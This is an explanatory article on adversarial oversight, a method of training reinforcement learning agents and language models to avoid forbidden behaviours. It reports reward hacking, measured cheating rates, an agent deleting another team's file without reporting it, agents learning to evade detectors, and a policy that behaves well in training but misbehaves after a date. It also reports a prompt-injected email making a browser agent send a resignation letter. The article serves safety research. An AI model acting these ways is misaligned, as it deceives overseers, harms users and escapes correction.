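# Adversarial oversight: training reinforcement learning agents to avoid specified behaviours

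## What is adversarial oversight, and why is ordinary training not enough?

Adversarial oversight is a way of training an artificial intelligence system in which an overseer looks for specified bad behaviour while the system is still learning. The overseer may be a person, a model or both. Developers reward the overseer for finding the behaviour, or for recognising it correctly, and penalise the system for each case the overseer catches. They continue until the overseer finds nothing more. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Ordinary reinforcement learning can make a bad behaviour rare, but adversarial oversight is meant to eliminate it.

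Adversarial oversight covers several designs. In one, a model constructs difficult situations and is rewarded when the agent misbehaves in them. In another, a trained detector checks records of the agent's ordinary attempts and lowers the score of any it flags. People can also search for failures themselves, either alone or with a model.

### Reinforcement learning and forbidden behaviour

The agent is the system that learns. It receives observations, such as camera images or the text of a request, and responds with actions. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions from observations, and in current systems this is usually a large neural network. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, and a transcript is the ordered record of its observations and actions. Developers choose a reward function, which gives the agent a numerical score, called the reward, for how well it did. The training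 algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely, and the average reward rises over many episodes. Developers do not directly choose the behaviour that the agent learns in order to get this reward.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate how a reinforcement learning agent can go wrong. The robot should experiment with different ways of mopping, since that is how it learns, but it should never put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. This is a forbidden behaviour, meaning one that developers specify in advance and that the agent must never show, whatever the reward.

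Sometimes bad behaviour does bring reward. If the robot's reward depends on how few messes it sees, it can get full reward by closing its eyes. This is called reward hacking: getting high reward by exploiting a flaw in how reward is measured instead of doing the task. Language models trained in a similar way have the same problem. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer sets tasks, a reward function scores the model's attempts, and the model sometimes finds a way to score highly without solving the task as intended.

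Better reward functions reduce the problem, but there is reason to expect it to persist. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the gap between what developers want, which nobody can compute in full, and the reward they compute instead. That reward may come from human ratings, another model's ratings or automatic checks such as unit tests run on code, and each leaves something out. For example, a checker that tests only the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a correct guess with invented reasoning.

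### Acceptable behaviour and good performance

Requiring an agent to avoid a few behaviours demands much less than requiring a perfect reward function. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, adopts a standard called acceptability from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The standard has two conditions. Developers can be satisfied with an agent that always behaves acceptably and earns high reward on average, and requiring acceptable behaviour every time should not make a hard task much harder.

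Acceptable behaviour is different from good performance. An agent can make honest mistakes, or do nothing useful, and still behave acceptably. A cleaning robot that misses a stain or stands in a corner all day cleans poorly, but its behaviour is acceptable. A robot that cleans very well and puts its mop into an electrical outlet once a year performs well but behaves unacceptably. The two standards also require different kinds of evidence. An agent's performance only has to be good on average, because a bad afternoon of cleaning wastes only that afternoon, but its behaviour has to be acceptable every time.

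The second condition limits what developers can sensibly forbid. "Never make a mistake" fails it because no agent could comply on a difficult task. The agent must also have a permitted action in every situation it might face, so the judge (the part of the overseer that decides whether a transcript contains the forbidden behaviour) has to consider what the agent decided as well as what happened. If the judge considered only outcomes, no policy would pass, because a burst pipe could short-circuit the outlet whatever the robot did. The mop is an easy case to judge, but Hubinger's own candidates for acceptability include non-deception and corrigibility (roughly, going along with human correction), and it may not be clear from a transcript whether an agent has met either of them.

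### What a penalty on observed violations leaves open

The obvious remedy is to put the ban into the reward. Developers subtract a penalty λ whenever they observe a violation, so that the training algorithm maximises

average task reward − λ × p

where p is the probability of an observed violation in the situations that training supplies. Hubinger expects something of this sort to form part of any safe system. The difficulty is that the whole expression is an average. With a penalty of 1,000 points and a violation once in ten million episodes, the expected cost to the agent is 0.0001 points per episode, which a very small gain in task reward would outweigh. Raising λ looks like the answer, but the algorithm learns from the episodes it actually runs. If none of them contains a violation, the penalty never comes into play, and a λ of a million has the same effect as a λ of one.

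A penalty of this kind therefore gives average-case reliability at best, where the agent rarely violates the ban in situations drawn in the same way as the training situations. But the ban requires worst-case reliability, where the agent avoids the forbidden behaviour in every situation that could arise, including ones that never occurred in training.

Even the average-case assurance covers only the violations somebody notices. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an automated monitor to count how often models break the rules of its evaluations, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some violations. Missed violations do more harm during training, because the agent adapts to whatever the monitor fails to catch. Hu and colleagues warn that penalising detected cheating can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor cannot detect.

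Deployment also differs from training. Amodei and colleagues point out that strategies a robot learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. Hubinger raises a further concern about agents whose policies do their own planning or search. Training shapes the objective of that search only indirectly, through the reward. In a new environment, such an agent could remain competent but pursue a different objective from the one its developers intended, and its behaviour in training would not have revealed the problem.

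### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose, though, that deployment is exactly like training and the judge misses nothing. Hubinger uses a simple model to work out what developers can conclude if they run n training episodes and see no violation.

Each episode has the same unknown probability p of a violation, independently of the others. Before training, every value of p between 0 and 1 counts as equally likely, an assumption that statisticians call a uniform prior. For a given p, the chance that all n episodes are clean is (1 − p)^n. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns the uniform prior into a new distribution for p with density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, which for large n sits almost entirely near zero. The chance that the next m episodes are clean as well is the average of (1 − p)^m over that distribution, which comes to (n + 1)/(n +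 m + 1). The chance of at least one violation in those m episodes is what remains:

m / (n + m + 1)

After a million clean training episodes, the risk is therefore about 0.1% over the next 1,000 episodes, about 9% over the next 100,000, and one half over the next million. The risk depends almost entirely on how long deployment lasts relative to training, which is a problem for any system that many people will use. Developers would first need about 9.9 million clean episodes to bring the risk over the next 100,000 down to 1%.

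Under the same assumptions, the chance of two or more violations in those 100,000 episodes is about 0.8%, roughly the square of the chance of one. Hubinger sees some hope in this for systems that can tolerate a single violation, but it doesn't help with a behaviour that must never happen.

How much to trust the 9% depends on the prior. The uniform prior gives no special weight to the possibility that the agent never commits the violation. Someone who started with a 50% probability that the rate is exactly zero would be nearly certain of it after a million clean episodes. That certainty would come mostly from how the prior splits its weight between zero and all other rates, because the episodes provide hardly any evidence for distinguishing a rate of zero from a rate of one in ten million. An agent with the latter rate would still produce a million clean episodes about 90% of the time. The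 formula is best used as a rough guide to how slowly assurance grows with the number of clean episodes.

Deliberate misbehaviour changes the figure little if the agent cannot tell training from deployment. Hubinger considers an agent of this kind that misbehaves at random, aiming to commit at least one violation in deployment. Suppose it behaves in each episode with probability q, and a single violation in training ends its chances. Its best strategy is to choose the q that maximises q^n × (1 − q^m), the probability that it behaves in all n training episodes and then commits at least one violation in m deployment episodes. The maximum is at q^m = n/(n + m), so an agent that gets through training without a violation commits at least one in deployment with probability m/(n + m), almost exactly the figure from the uniform prior.

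This reasoning therefore depends on the demanding assumption that training and deployment are alike, which Hubinger takes to require no detectable difference between them. The date alone could break this assumption, because an agent whose input includes recent web text may be able to work out roughly when it is running. A policy that misbehaves only after a certain date would behave well in any number of training episodes run before then. For such an agent, m/(n + m + 1) does not measure the risk, however large n is.

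In adversarial oversight, an overseer searches for situations where the agent might misbehave instead of waiting for them to come up. If the overseer suspects that the cleaning robot mishandles electrical outlets, it can put the robot in a room full of them, with a wet mop and a stain on the wall beside one outlet. If the robot still behaves well, the developers have evidence that they might not have gotten from a million ordinary cleaning shifts. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the overseer is at finding failures.

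### Cheating by current agents

Violations are not rare among most current agents. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One of its measures is how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further Gray Swan results of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent told to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

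These rates are very uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Even the lowest rate on the list, 0.8%, is high for a behaviour that must never occur. An agent that cheats at that rate has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred similar, independent tasks.

### Origins in 2016

The idea of setting an overseer against the agent took shape in 2016, in two versions with different targets. Amodei and colleagues called their version "adversarial reward functions" and listed it among ten preliminary remedies for reward hacking. They observed that an agent is in effect an adversary of its reward function, since it gains from any flaw it can find there, while the reward function is fixed and cannot respond. They suggested making the reward function an agent too, one that would explore and look for cases that the system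 in training rates high and a human rates low. They compared this to generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network imitates real data, a second tries to tell the imitations from the real data, and each improves by competing with the other. The proposal is a single paragraph and reports no experiment.

Christiano, who also co-wrote that paper, wrote two blog posts in May 2016 about preventing catastrophes, events so bad that even one is too many, such as a self-driving car speeding through a residential street and hitting a pedestrian. In his version, the overseer searches for situations in which the agent would cause such an event, and the agent trains on what the overseer finds. The judge can also assess invented transcripts, so this training can begin before the agent has acted in the real world. Christiano thought the method had serious problems and did not expect it to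 be enough on its own. Hubinger's 2019 essay develops Christiano's version, including his suggestion that an overseer unable to stage a situation could work from a description of it, known as a pseudo-input.

The first version checks the scoring for errors and the second checks the agent's conduct, but both need a checker more capable than the agent. Amodei and colleagues wrote that the checking agent would have to be more powerful than the agent it checks, "in a somewhat subtle sense" that they did not specify. Christiano wanted a powerful system to be judged by a team of people and AI more competent than the system itself.

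## What do the overseer and the agent each do during training?

The overseer constructs situations in which the agent may misbehave, judges the resulting transcripts, looks inside the agent for signs of trouble, and sets the penalty for each violation. Because these are separate jobs, an overseer can be more capable than the agent in one respect and less capable in another. A single model could do all four, but most designs divide them among people, models and ordinary programs. The agent's only job is to earn as much task reward as it can after penalties.

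### The agent's job

The training algorithm looks for a policy that maximises

E[ r(τ) − λ c(τ) ]

This is the penalised average from ordinary training, written in terms of each transcript τ and its task reward r(τ). The verdict c(τ) is 1 if the judge finds the forbidden behaviour in the transcript and 0 if not, and E is the average over training episodes. Adversarial oversight changes which episodes are averaged, because the overseer supplies some of them. In some designs the judge also keeps learning, so its verdicts change too. The agent does not have to cooperate with the overseer or know anything about it.

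The formula has to keep the task reward, because otherwise the agent could avoid every penalty by doing nothing. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, where they trained one language model to play both an attacker that writes requests and a defender that answers them. Separate models score the result. If every request were harmful, the defender could avoid losing by refusing them all. Some rounds therefore start from a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, such as a request for a program that reads public government files instead of one that deletes government files. The defender loses points for refusing a harmless request or giving a harmful answer, and the attacker gains the points the defender loses.

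### Searching for situations

People who search for failures by hand, a practice known as red teaming, sometimes use software to help. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, people used a purpose-built tool to look for mistakes in a filter that was meant to reject passages in which somebody gets injured.

A model can also search for failures alone. *PROBE* (2026) trains a small language model to test a travel-booking agent that runs on a much larger model. The small model plays the customer and writes one message at a time. It has no access to the rules that the agent must follow and learns only from a numerical score. Many of the agent's failures come several harmless messages after the opening request, when the agent has to confirm or validate something, so a searcher limited to single messages would miss them. The agent stays fixed throughout, so *PROBE* finds failures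 but does not correct them.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a system that trains both an attacker and the agent it attacks. Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent, and a prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent will read, such as an email. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to write these injections. The model sends a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a record of what the agent did. The model can revise its draft several times before committing to a final version. In one case, a planted email led the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. The model also found strategies that a campaign of human testing had missed. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent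 against this attacker, giving priority to the attacks that still work.

Some searchers choose only how an episode starts. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested a simulated driver by choosing the shape of the track and then letting the episode run. Other searchers act throughout the episode. In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a trained adversary disturbs a simulated car while the agent drives it, and is more effective than random disturbances. Such a searcher can respond to what the agent does, but it has far more possibilities to choose from.

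Every searcher needs limits, because it will otherwise find ways to win that are useless to developers. *PROBE* fits its scenarios to the agent's database so that the searcher cannot score with impossible requests. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) lets an attacker reword a request but checks that the new wording keeps the original meaning. Without this check, the attacker could turn a harmless request into a harmful one, wait for the defender to refuse it, and collect the reward for an unjustified refusal.

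### Judging transcripts

In a simulation, the judge can be a few lines of code. Uesato and colleagues count any collision with a wall as a driving failure, and a simulated humanoid fails when its head drops below a set height. Most behaviours that developers want to forbid in language models have no simple test. A person can read the transcripts, as Christiano intended for weak systems, but people are too slow to read millions of them.

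Many recent designs use a language model as the judge. The judge in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) applies written rules about prohibited uses and scores each answer from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more serious violations. Paulus and colleagues instead ask their judge which of two answers is better, because language models compare answers more accurately than they score them. For a strictly forbidden behaviour, however, the judge must also be able to reject both answers. Otherwise, when both contain a violation, one is still preferred, and the agent learns to produce the milder violation.

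Searching for failures and judging them should be separate jobs. If the searcher were rewarded for each failure and also decided what counted as one, it could maximise its reward by calling everything a failure. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), a system for testing agents, separates the two jobs. One model conducts the trial, and several others then score the complete transcript, each citing the turns that support its score. Reading the whole transcript lets them catch failures that build up gradually, such as an agent drifting from its rules over a long conversation.

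Several judges may not be independent, though. Paulus and colleagues run all of their judges on one language model with different instructions, so a blind spot in that model could affect every verdict.

### Inspecting the agent's internals

Two agents can produce identical transcripts for different reasons. For example, one may have stayed out of the road because it was dangerous, and the other because it had nothing to gain by crossing. An overseer that can inspect the agent may be able to tell which reason applies, and can then construct a situation in which crossing would benefit the agent.

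OpenAI gives its attacker a limited form of this access. The simulator returns a record that includes the browser agent's written reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outside users. This should help the attacker find weaknesses before outsiders do. However, the written reasoning may leave out some of what determined the agent's choice.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the overseer checks whether an answer deserved its high score. It does this by reading the activations of the reward model, a network that scores answers in place of people. Activations are the numbers a network computes between input and output. The overseer reads the reward model's activations rather than the agent's because reward hacking exploits flaws in the reward model.

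Christiano argued in 2018 that inspection is most likely to catch failures that require skill. An agent becomes skilful only at what it practises in training, so whatever would produce such a failure should already be active during ordinary training, where an overseer could look for it. Christiano also warned that if developers keep finding failures by inspection and training them away, they may be left with the failures they can't understand.

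### Setting the penalty

The penalty has to outweigh anything the agent can gain by misbehaving. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) worked out how large the penalty must be for tasks that end in either a safe or an unsafe state. In their simplest example, which has four states, the agent loses one point for each ordinary step, and the unsafe state is nearer than the goal. If the penalty for the unsafe state is 1, the best policy is to go straight there because this ends the task sooner, but with any penalty above 2, it is best to go to the goal.

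As long as the highest reward for a step is zero or more, the general formula for the threshold is

(R_max − R_min) × D / C

R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest task rewards for a single step. D is the largest average number of steps taken by any policy that eventually finishes. C, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. In the example, rewards run from −1 to 0, D is 2 and C is 1, which gives the threshold of 2. If chance played a larger part and C were 0.5, with the other values unchanged, the threshold would be 4.

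With a penalty above the threshold, the best policy minimises the probability of an unsafe ending, whatever the task rewards are. That probability may still be above zero if the environment is unpredictable, and training may not reach the best policy. A large enough penalty would exceed any threshold, but Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that larger penalties slowed learning. Since C and D are hard to measure in practice, their algorithm starts with a small penalty and raises it using the agent's own estimates of future reward.

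Developers can also let the penalty follow the violations. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ in such methods as a learned price. After each round of training, the usual rule is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(v − b))

where v is the observed rate of violations, b is the rate that developers are willing to allow, and η controls how fast the price moves. If the price moves too slowly, violations continue, and if it moves too fast, the agent becomes overcautious. A strict ban is a special case. The allowed rate b is then zero, v − b can never be negative, and the price can only rise or stay where it is. It stays where it is whenever v is zero, so, like a fixed penalty, it does nothing about violations that nobody has found.

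### Christiano's training game

Christiano's 2016 procedure gives every catastrophic transcript a fixed reward of −1. This is lower than any task reward, which ranges from 0 to 1 per episode.

If time were unlimited, developers could train the agent to avoid catastrophes by running it in every possible environment before each real episode. Whenever they got a catastrophic transcript, they would add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again. There are far too many environments for this, so Christiano replaces the exhaustive search with an adversary that learns which environments to search.

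The agent, A, and the adversary, B, take turns. A chooses actions, and B plays the part of the environment by choosing what A observes. If A drives a car, for example, B supplies the first camera images, A steers, and B supplies the next images in response. Before each real episode, training goes through these steps:

1. Set the count of clean games to zero.
2. Let A and B alternate moves until they have produced a transcript.
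3. If the judge finds the transcript catastrophic, add it to A's training data with a reward of −1 and to B's with a reward of +1, then return to step 1.
4. If the transcript is clean, add it to B's training data with a reward of −1 and raise the count by one.
5. If the count is still below N, return to step 2. Otherwise, run the real episode.

A gets no points for a clean game, so it learns from the games only what to avoid, and it learns the task itself from real episodes. B loses a point for every clean game, which discourages it from choosing situations that A already handles well. The count goes back to zero after each catastrophe because the correction changes A slightly, and a correction in one situation can cause a new failure in another.

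B could win easily if it could invent any observations, for instance by showing the car an empty road and then a pedestrian one centimetre from the bumper. The judge therefore checks both that A made a catastrophically bad decision and that A's observations were plausible enough for developers to reasonably expect A to cope with them.

The judge works only between real episodes. It can take hours to review a transcript from a game, but A cannot consult it during a real episode, because a car about to turn, for example, cannot wait for someone to review the turn. A therefore has to learn what the judge knows beforehand, through training. In other designs, a person or a model blocks dangerous actions as they happen. A catastrophe in a real episode counts as a failure of the whole procedure.

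If N is 20, the judge must give at least 20 million verdicts for a million real episodes, so even a team of people would soon have to hand most of the judging to a model. Whether the games ever end, and what a long run of clean games guarantees, depends on assumptions about how well A and B learn.

### A delivery robot with one dangerous situation

A delivery robot, for example, might face eight situations, because the pavement may be wet or dry, the pavement may be blocked or clear, and the parcel may be late or on time. The robot drives safely in seven of them, but it swings out into traffic when the pavement is wet and blocked and the parcel is late. This combination comes up once in 10,000 runs of ordinary training, so even 1,000 runs have about a 90% chance of missing it.

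A searcher that picks one of the eight situations at random has a 1 in 8 chance of finding the failure in each game. The chance that it misses in all of 20 games is

(7/8)^20 ≈ 0.07

or about 7%. Twenty ordinary runs would miss it 99.8% of the time. The random searcher has no skill at all, and its whole advantage comes from ignoring how rare the situation is in the real world.

With eight situations, trying each one in turn would be simpler still. This stops working as the number of circumstances grows, because each new yes-or-no circumstance doubles the number of situations, and thirty circumstances produce more than a billion. If only one of those situations is dangerous, a random searcher with 20 games has about a 1 in 54 million chance of finding it.

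A learning searcher can do better when failures follow a pattern. Suppose that earlier in training, the robot swung into traffic whenever the pavement was blocked and the parcel was late, whether the weather was wet or dry. B won games in both the wet and dry cases and learned to favour them. Corrections then fixed the dry case but not the wet one. If B still divides its games evenly between the two, it has a 1 in 2 chance of finding the remaining failure in each game, and the chance of missing it 20 times in a row falls to (1/2)^20, about one in a million. Without that history, B would get −1 in every game until its first win, and until then it would learn only which situations don't produce a failure.

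Uesato and colleagues used the same principle in their tests. They trained a model to predict failures from the records of earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which failed more often, and then ran the final agent in the situations with the highest predicted risk. For the typical driving agent, random testing needed 1,000 episodes on average to find a crash and the guided search needed 5. For the humanoid, the figures were 110,000 and 33. The approach works only if the final agent fails in similar ways to the earlier versions, as it did in both simulations.

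Once B has found the robot's failure, training can begin to correct it. Suppose the task reward is 1 for swinging out, since the parcel then arrives sooner, and 0.6 for waiting until the pavement clears. The catastrophic transcript goes into the training data with a reward of −1, which makes waiting the better choice, and the training algorithm shifts some probability from swinging out to waiting. A single transcript may shift only a little, but B has just earned +1 in this situation, so it tends to return to it, and each further failure brings another correction. As the robot improves, B wins less often there and starts to try other situations.

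The robot may still have the flaw after 20 games without a violation. Suppose it still swings out 1% of the time in the dangerous situation. Even if B chooses that situation in every game, the robot has an 82% chance of passing all 20. Developers would need 299 games to bring that chance below 5%. In ordinary use, the robot would still swing into traffic about once in a million runs, which is a great improvement but falls short of a ban.

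Corrections also affect situations that B never tried. If the policy is a neural network, a correction for a wet, blocked pavement will probably change what the robot does on other blocked pavements. It could make the robot usefully more careful there, or make it wait every time a parcel is late. The task reward from real episodes has to counteract this excess caution.

### Searchers and detectors

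B attacks the robot by choosing its situations, whereas a detector leaves that choice to ordinary training and only scores what the agent does.

With a searcher, the agent's training algorithm and the searcher's have these objectives:

agent: maximise E[ r(τ) − λ c(τ) ]

searcher: maximise E[ c(τ) ]

The searcher chooses the situations, the agent acts in them, and both averages are taken over the resulting transcripts. The verdict c(τ) appears in both lines, with opposite effects. The task reward appears only in the agent's line, so the searcher is neither rewarded nor penalised for how well the agent does its job.

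Some designs are zero-sum games, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. Liu and colleagues start from a single score that the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower, and *Be Your Own Red Teamer* also gives its two players opposite rewards. Paulus and colleagues object that this makes the attacker's task too easy. Their defender should answer harmless requests and steer harmful ones towards safe information. Gibberish does neither, so an attacker with the opposite reward could win by getting the defender to produce it. Paulus and colleagues instead reward the attacker only when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless, or the reverse. For a ban, the same reasoning favours a searcher whose reward depends only on the forbidden behaviour.

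With a detector, the objectives are:

agent: maximise E[ r(τ) − λ d(τ) ]

detector: minimise E[ −c(τ) log d(τ) − (1 − c(τ)) log(1 − d(τ)) ]

Here d(τ) is the detector's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the transcript contains the forbidden behaviour. The correct answer, c(τ), comes from labels given by people or a more careful judge. The detector's objective is a loss, a standard measure of error for yes-or-no predictions. If a transcript contains the forbidden behaviour, an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and an estimate of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. False alarms also increase the loss, so the detector cannot do well by flagging everything.

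The agent's reward now depends on d, not c. Suppose a violation brings 5 extra points of task reward and λ is 20. If the detector is certain of the violation, the agent loses 15 points overall. If the agent happens to find a version of the violation that the detector rates at only 0.1, the penalty is 2 points and the agent gains 3. Training will then make that version more common, so a detector's miss can make the agent worse than it was before. By contrast, if the searcher B never tries the wet, blocked pavement with a late parcel, the games leave the robot's flaw uncorrected but do not reward the robot for it.

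*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) rates a system's incentive to exploit a helper model as high when the system gets its reward from the helper, and as low when the system only learns to imitate examples. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes an early case in which a learned model blocked an agent's dangerous moves in a video game until, after 16 million frames, the agent found a corner of the screen where the model failed.

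Beigi and colleagues try to prepare a detector for this pressure before it meets the agent. They first train a language model called the Hacker, which stands in for a badly behaved agent. Its reward is

R + λ_A log A

where R is the reward model's score and A is the detector's estimate that the answer is genuine. (A further term keeps the Hacker's writing close to normal language.) The Hacker does best with answers that exploit the reward model and still look genuine. The detector, which they call the Auditor, trains on the answers that the Hacker produces. It also goes back over old tricks that still fool it, an idea that oversight leagues extend by keeping many past opponents in play.

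The Auditor then stops learning, and the real agent starts training. The agent's reward is R × A^γ, where γ controls how strongly the Auditor affects the reward. An answer that the Auditor rates as almost certainly fake gets a reward near zero, however high its original score. This works as a penalty only when R is positive. If R is −5, γ is 1 and the Auditor assigns a 90% probability that the answer is fake, then A is 0.1 and the reward rises to −0.5, so the agent does better by producing answers that look fake. Subtracting a penalty avoids this problem.

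Freezing the Auditor also gives the agent a fixed target again, which was the weakness that Amodei and colleagues saw in ordinary reward functions. Beigi and colleagues reply that the Hacker was trying to evade the Auditor, so the Auditor should withstand the milder pressure from an agent in ordinary training. That seems reasonable if the Hacker was at least as good at evasion as the agent will become.

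Many designs with a searcher also contain a detector. Liu and colleagues, for example, use trained models as judges, whose verdicts set the rewards of both the attacker and the defender. A judge's mistake can therefore reward the defender for giving a harmful answer or the attacker for drawing out a harmless one. If recorded violations fall, the defender may have improved, or its violations may have become harder to recognise. To find out which, developers need a more careful judge to check some of the transcripts that the first judge passed.

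## What does the contest guarantee in theory, and on what assumptions?

With a perfect judge and unlimited time, a search for failures could guarantee that an agent never shows the forbidden behaviour, even in situations unlike any in ordinary training. Practical designs replace the unlimited search with an opponent that learns. The guarantee then holds only if the judge is right, the opponent can construct every situation that matters, and training continues until neither side can improve. A detector gives a weaker assurance because it can make the behaviour unrewarding only while the detector keeps catching it.

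### Exhaustive search

In Christiano's exhaustive search, developers keep correcting the agent A until no possible environment leads it to a catastrophe. If A always acts the same way in the same situation, it cannot cause a catastrophe in the next episode, whatever that episode contains. Unlike a count of episodes without a catastrophe, this guarantee does not depend on deployment resembling training.

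Christiano argues that the corrections must eventually stop if some policy avoids catastrophe in every environment and A can learn it. Suppose A has 1,000 candidate policies, at least one of which is catastrophe-free. A follows one candidate until the search finds a catastrophe, then discards that candidate and tries another. It never discards a catastrophe-free candidate, so it needs at most 999 corrections.

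The general argument counts points instead of candidates. At each correction, A scores −1 in an environment where a catastrophe-free policy would have scored at least 0, so A falls at least one point behind that policy. In a real episode, where scores run from 0 to 1, A can gain at most one point on it. After k corrections and T real episodes, A is therefore at least k − T points behind. If B is the furthest that a competent learner can fall behind while it is still learning, then

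k ≤ B + T

This limits the number of corrections but not the time each search takes. If an episode has 20 steps, with 10 possible observations at each, there are 10^20 sequences of observations to try. A computer that tried a billion of them per second would need about 3,200 years, and it would have to start again after every correction. Each extra step multiplies the time by ten, and an agent that observes through a camera has far more than ten possible observations at each step.

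### Why the judge must assess decisions

The corrections never stop if every policy fails in some environment. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that this happens if the environment can do anything a computer program could do and the judge looks only at outcomes. Some environment then produces a catastrophe whatever the agent does, like the burst pipe that short-circuits the cleaning robot's outlet. The search finds a catastrophe every time, and the agent gets −1 for every action, so it doesn't learn which action to choose.

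The commenter suggested either limiting what the environment can do or having the judge assess whether the agent's actions would foreseeably cause harm. Christiano's judge does some of both, since it requires a catastrophically bad decision and plausible observations.

Judging decisions makes the problem solvable but narrows the guarantee. A delivery robot that passes every test could still injure somebody in an accident it could not have foreseen. Developers also have to specify how much foreseeable risk makes a decision unacceptable. Almost every delivery carries some risk, so a judge that tolerated none would prevent the robot from doing its job.

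### The zero-sum game

When a learning opponent replaces the exhaustive search, the theoretical results describe a Nash equilibrium where the contest could end. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

Liu and colleagues prove a result of this kind for their zero-sum game between an attacker and a defender. The judge scores each of the defender's answers −1 if it is unsafe and from 0 to 1 if it is safe, with higher scores for more helpful answers. At equilibrium, the defender's expected score is at least 0 on every prompt, including prompts that the attacker never sends.

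The proof is short. Let V be the average score at equilibrium and g(x) the defender's expected score on a prompt x.

1. The attacker could send x every time, which would make the average score g(x). Since the attacker cannot gain by switching, V ≤ g(x).
2. The defender could refuse every prompt, which would make the average score at least 0. Since the defender cannot gain by switching, V ≥ 0.

Together these give g(x) ≥ 0 for every x.

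The second step assumes that refusing is always possible and safe. That is reasonable for a chatbot, but a car at motorway speed has no equivalent safe option, since even braking can cause a crash. Liu and colleagues also penalise wrongful refusals in training, so they must penalise harmful answers more heavily, or refusing everything could score below 0.

Their training also includes rules that the theorem leaves out, such as requiring the attacker to keep a request's original meaning when rewriting it. In an appendix, they treat these rules as limits on the policies each player may use, and conclude that the theorem still holds against any permitted attacker.

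The proof needs some repair in this case, because the rules forbid the defender from refusing harmless requests, which excludes the defender in step 2 that refuses everything. The argument works again if some permitted defender can answer every harmless request safely and refuse the rest, and if a permitted attacker may send the same prompt every time. The first condition is a much stronger assumption than that refusing is safe.

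### From average scores to individual answers

A defender with an expected score of at least 0 can still give harmful answers to some prompts. Suppose the attacker has two prompts. The first is a harmful request, for which the best response is a refusal, scoring 0. The second is an ambiguous question, for which a good answer scores 1 and a harmful one scores −1. The attacker always sends the harmful request, and the defender always refuses it. If the defender faced the ambiguous question, it would give the good answer 60% of the time and the harmful one 40% of the time, for an expected score of 0.2.

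This is a Nash equilibrium because neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The attacker would do worse by sending the ambiguous question, since that would raise the score from 0 to 0.2. The defender never faces that question, so it would gain nothing by improving its answer. The equilibrium satisfies the theorem, but the defender would fail 40% of the time on a question that any user might ask.

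*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) rules this out with a stricter kind of equilibrium, called a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The attacker moves first, and the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, whether or not the attacker would send it. The defender's average score on a prompt can equal the best available score only if every answer it might give has that score. A safe refusal scores at least 0, so the best answer does too. Every answer the defender might give therefore scores at least 0, which means it is safe. In the example, the defender would have to give the good answer to the ambiguous question every time.

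This proof does not depend on the attacker, because a defender that responds as well as possible to every prompt is safe no matter who writes the prompts. The attacker is useful in training because it finds prompts to which the defender could respond better, and training does not directly improve the defender's responses to prompts that nobody sends.

A different scoring rule would also close the gap. In the example, the helpful answers scored high enough to offset the harmful ones. If every safe answer scored 0 and every unsafe answer −1, the expected score would be minus the probability of an unsafe answer. The theorem of Liu and colleagues would then imply that this probability is zero on every prompt. But the defender could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so it would need a separate reward for doing its task, and the game would no longer be zero-sum.

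### Games that are not zero-sum

Paulus and colleagues avoid a zero-sum game so that their attacker cannot win by making the defender produce gibberish. A game that enforces a ban need not be zero-sum either, because the agent can pursue task reward and still never violate the ban at equilibrium. Suppose the agent maximises its task reward minus a penalty λ for each violation, while the searcher maximises only the probability of a violation. At equilibrium, the searcher chooses only situations where that probability is highest. If the highest probability were above zero, the agent could switch to a permitted action in those situations. It would lose at most G, the most task reward a violation can bring, and avoid the penalty λ. If λ is greater than G, the agent would gain by switching, so the game would not be at equilibrium. The probability of a violation must therefore be zero in every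 situation. This argument assumes that a permitted action always exists, that the judge is right, and that the searcher can construct every situation.

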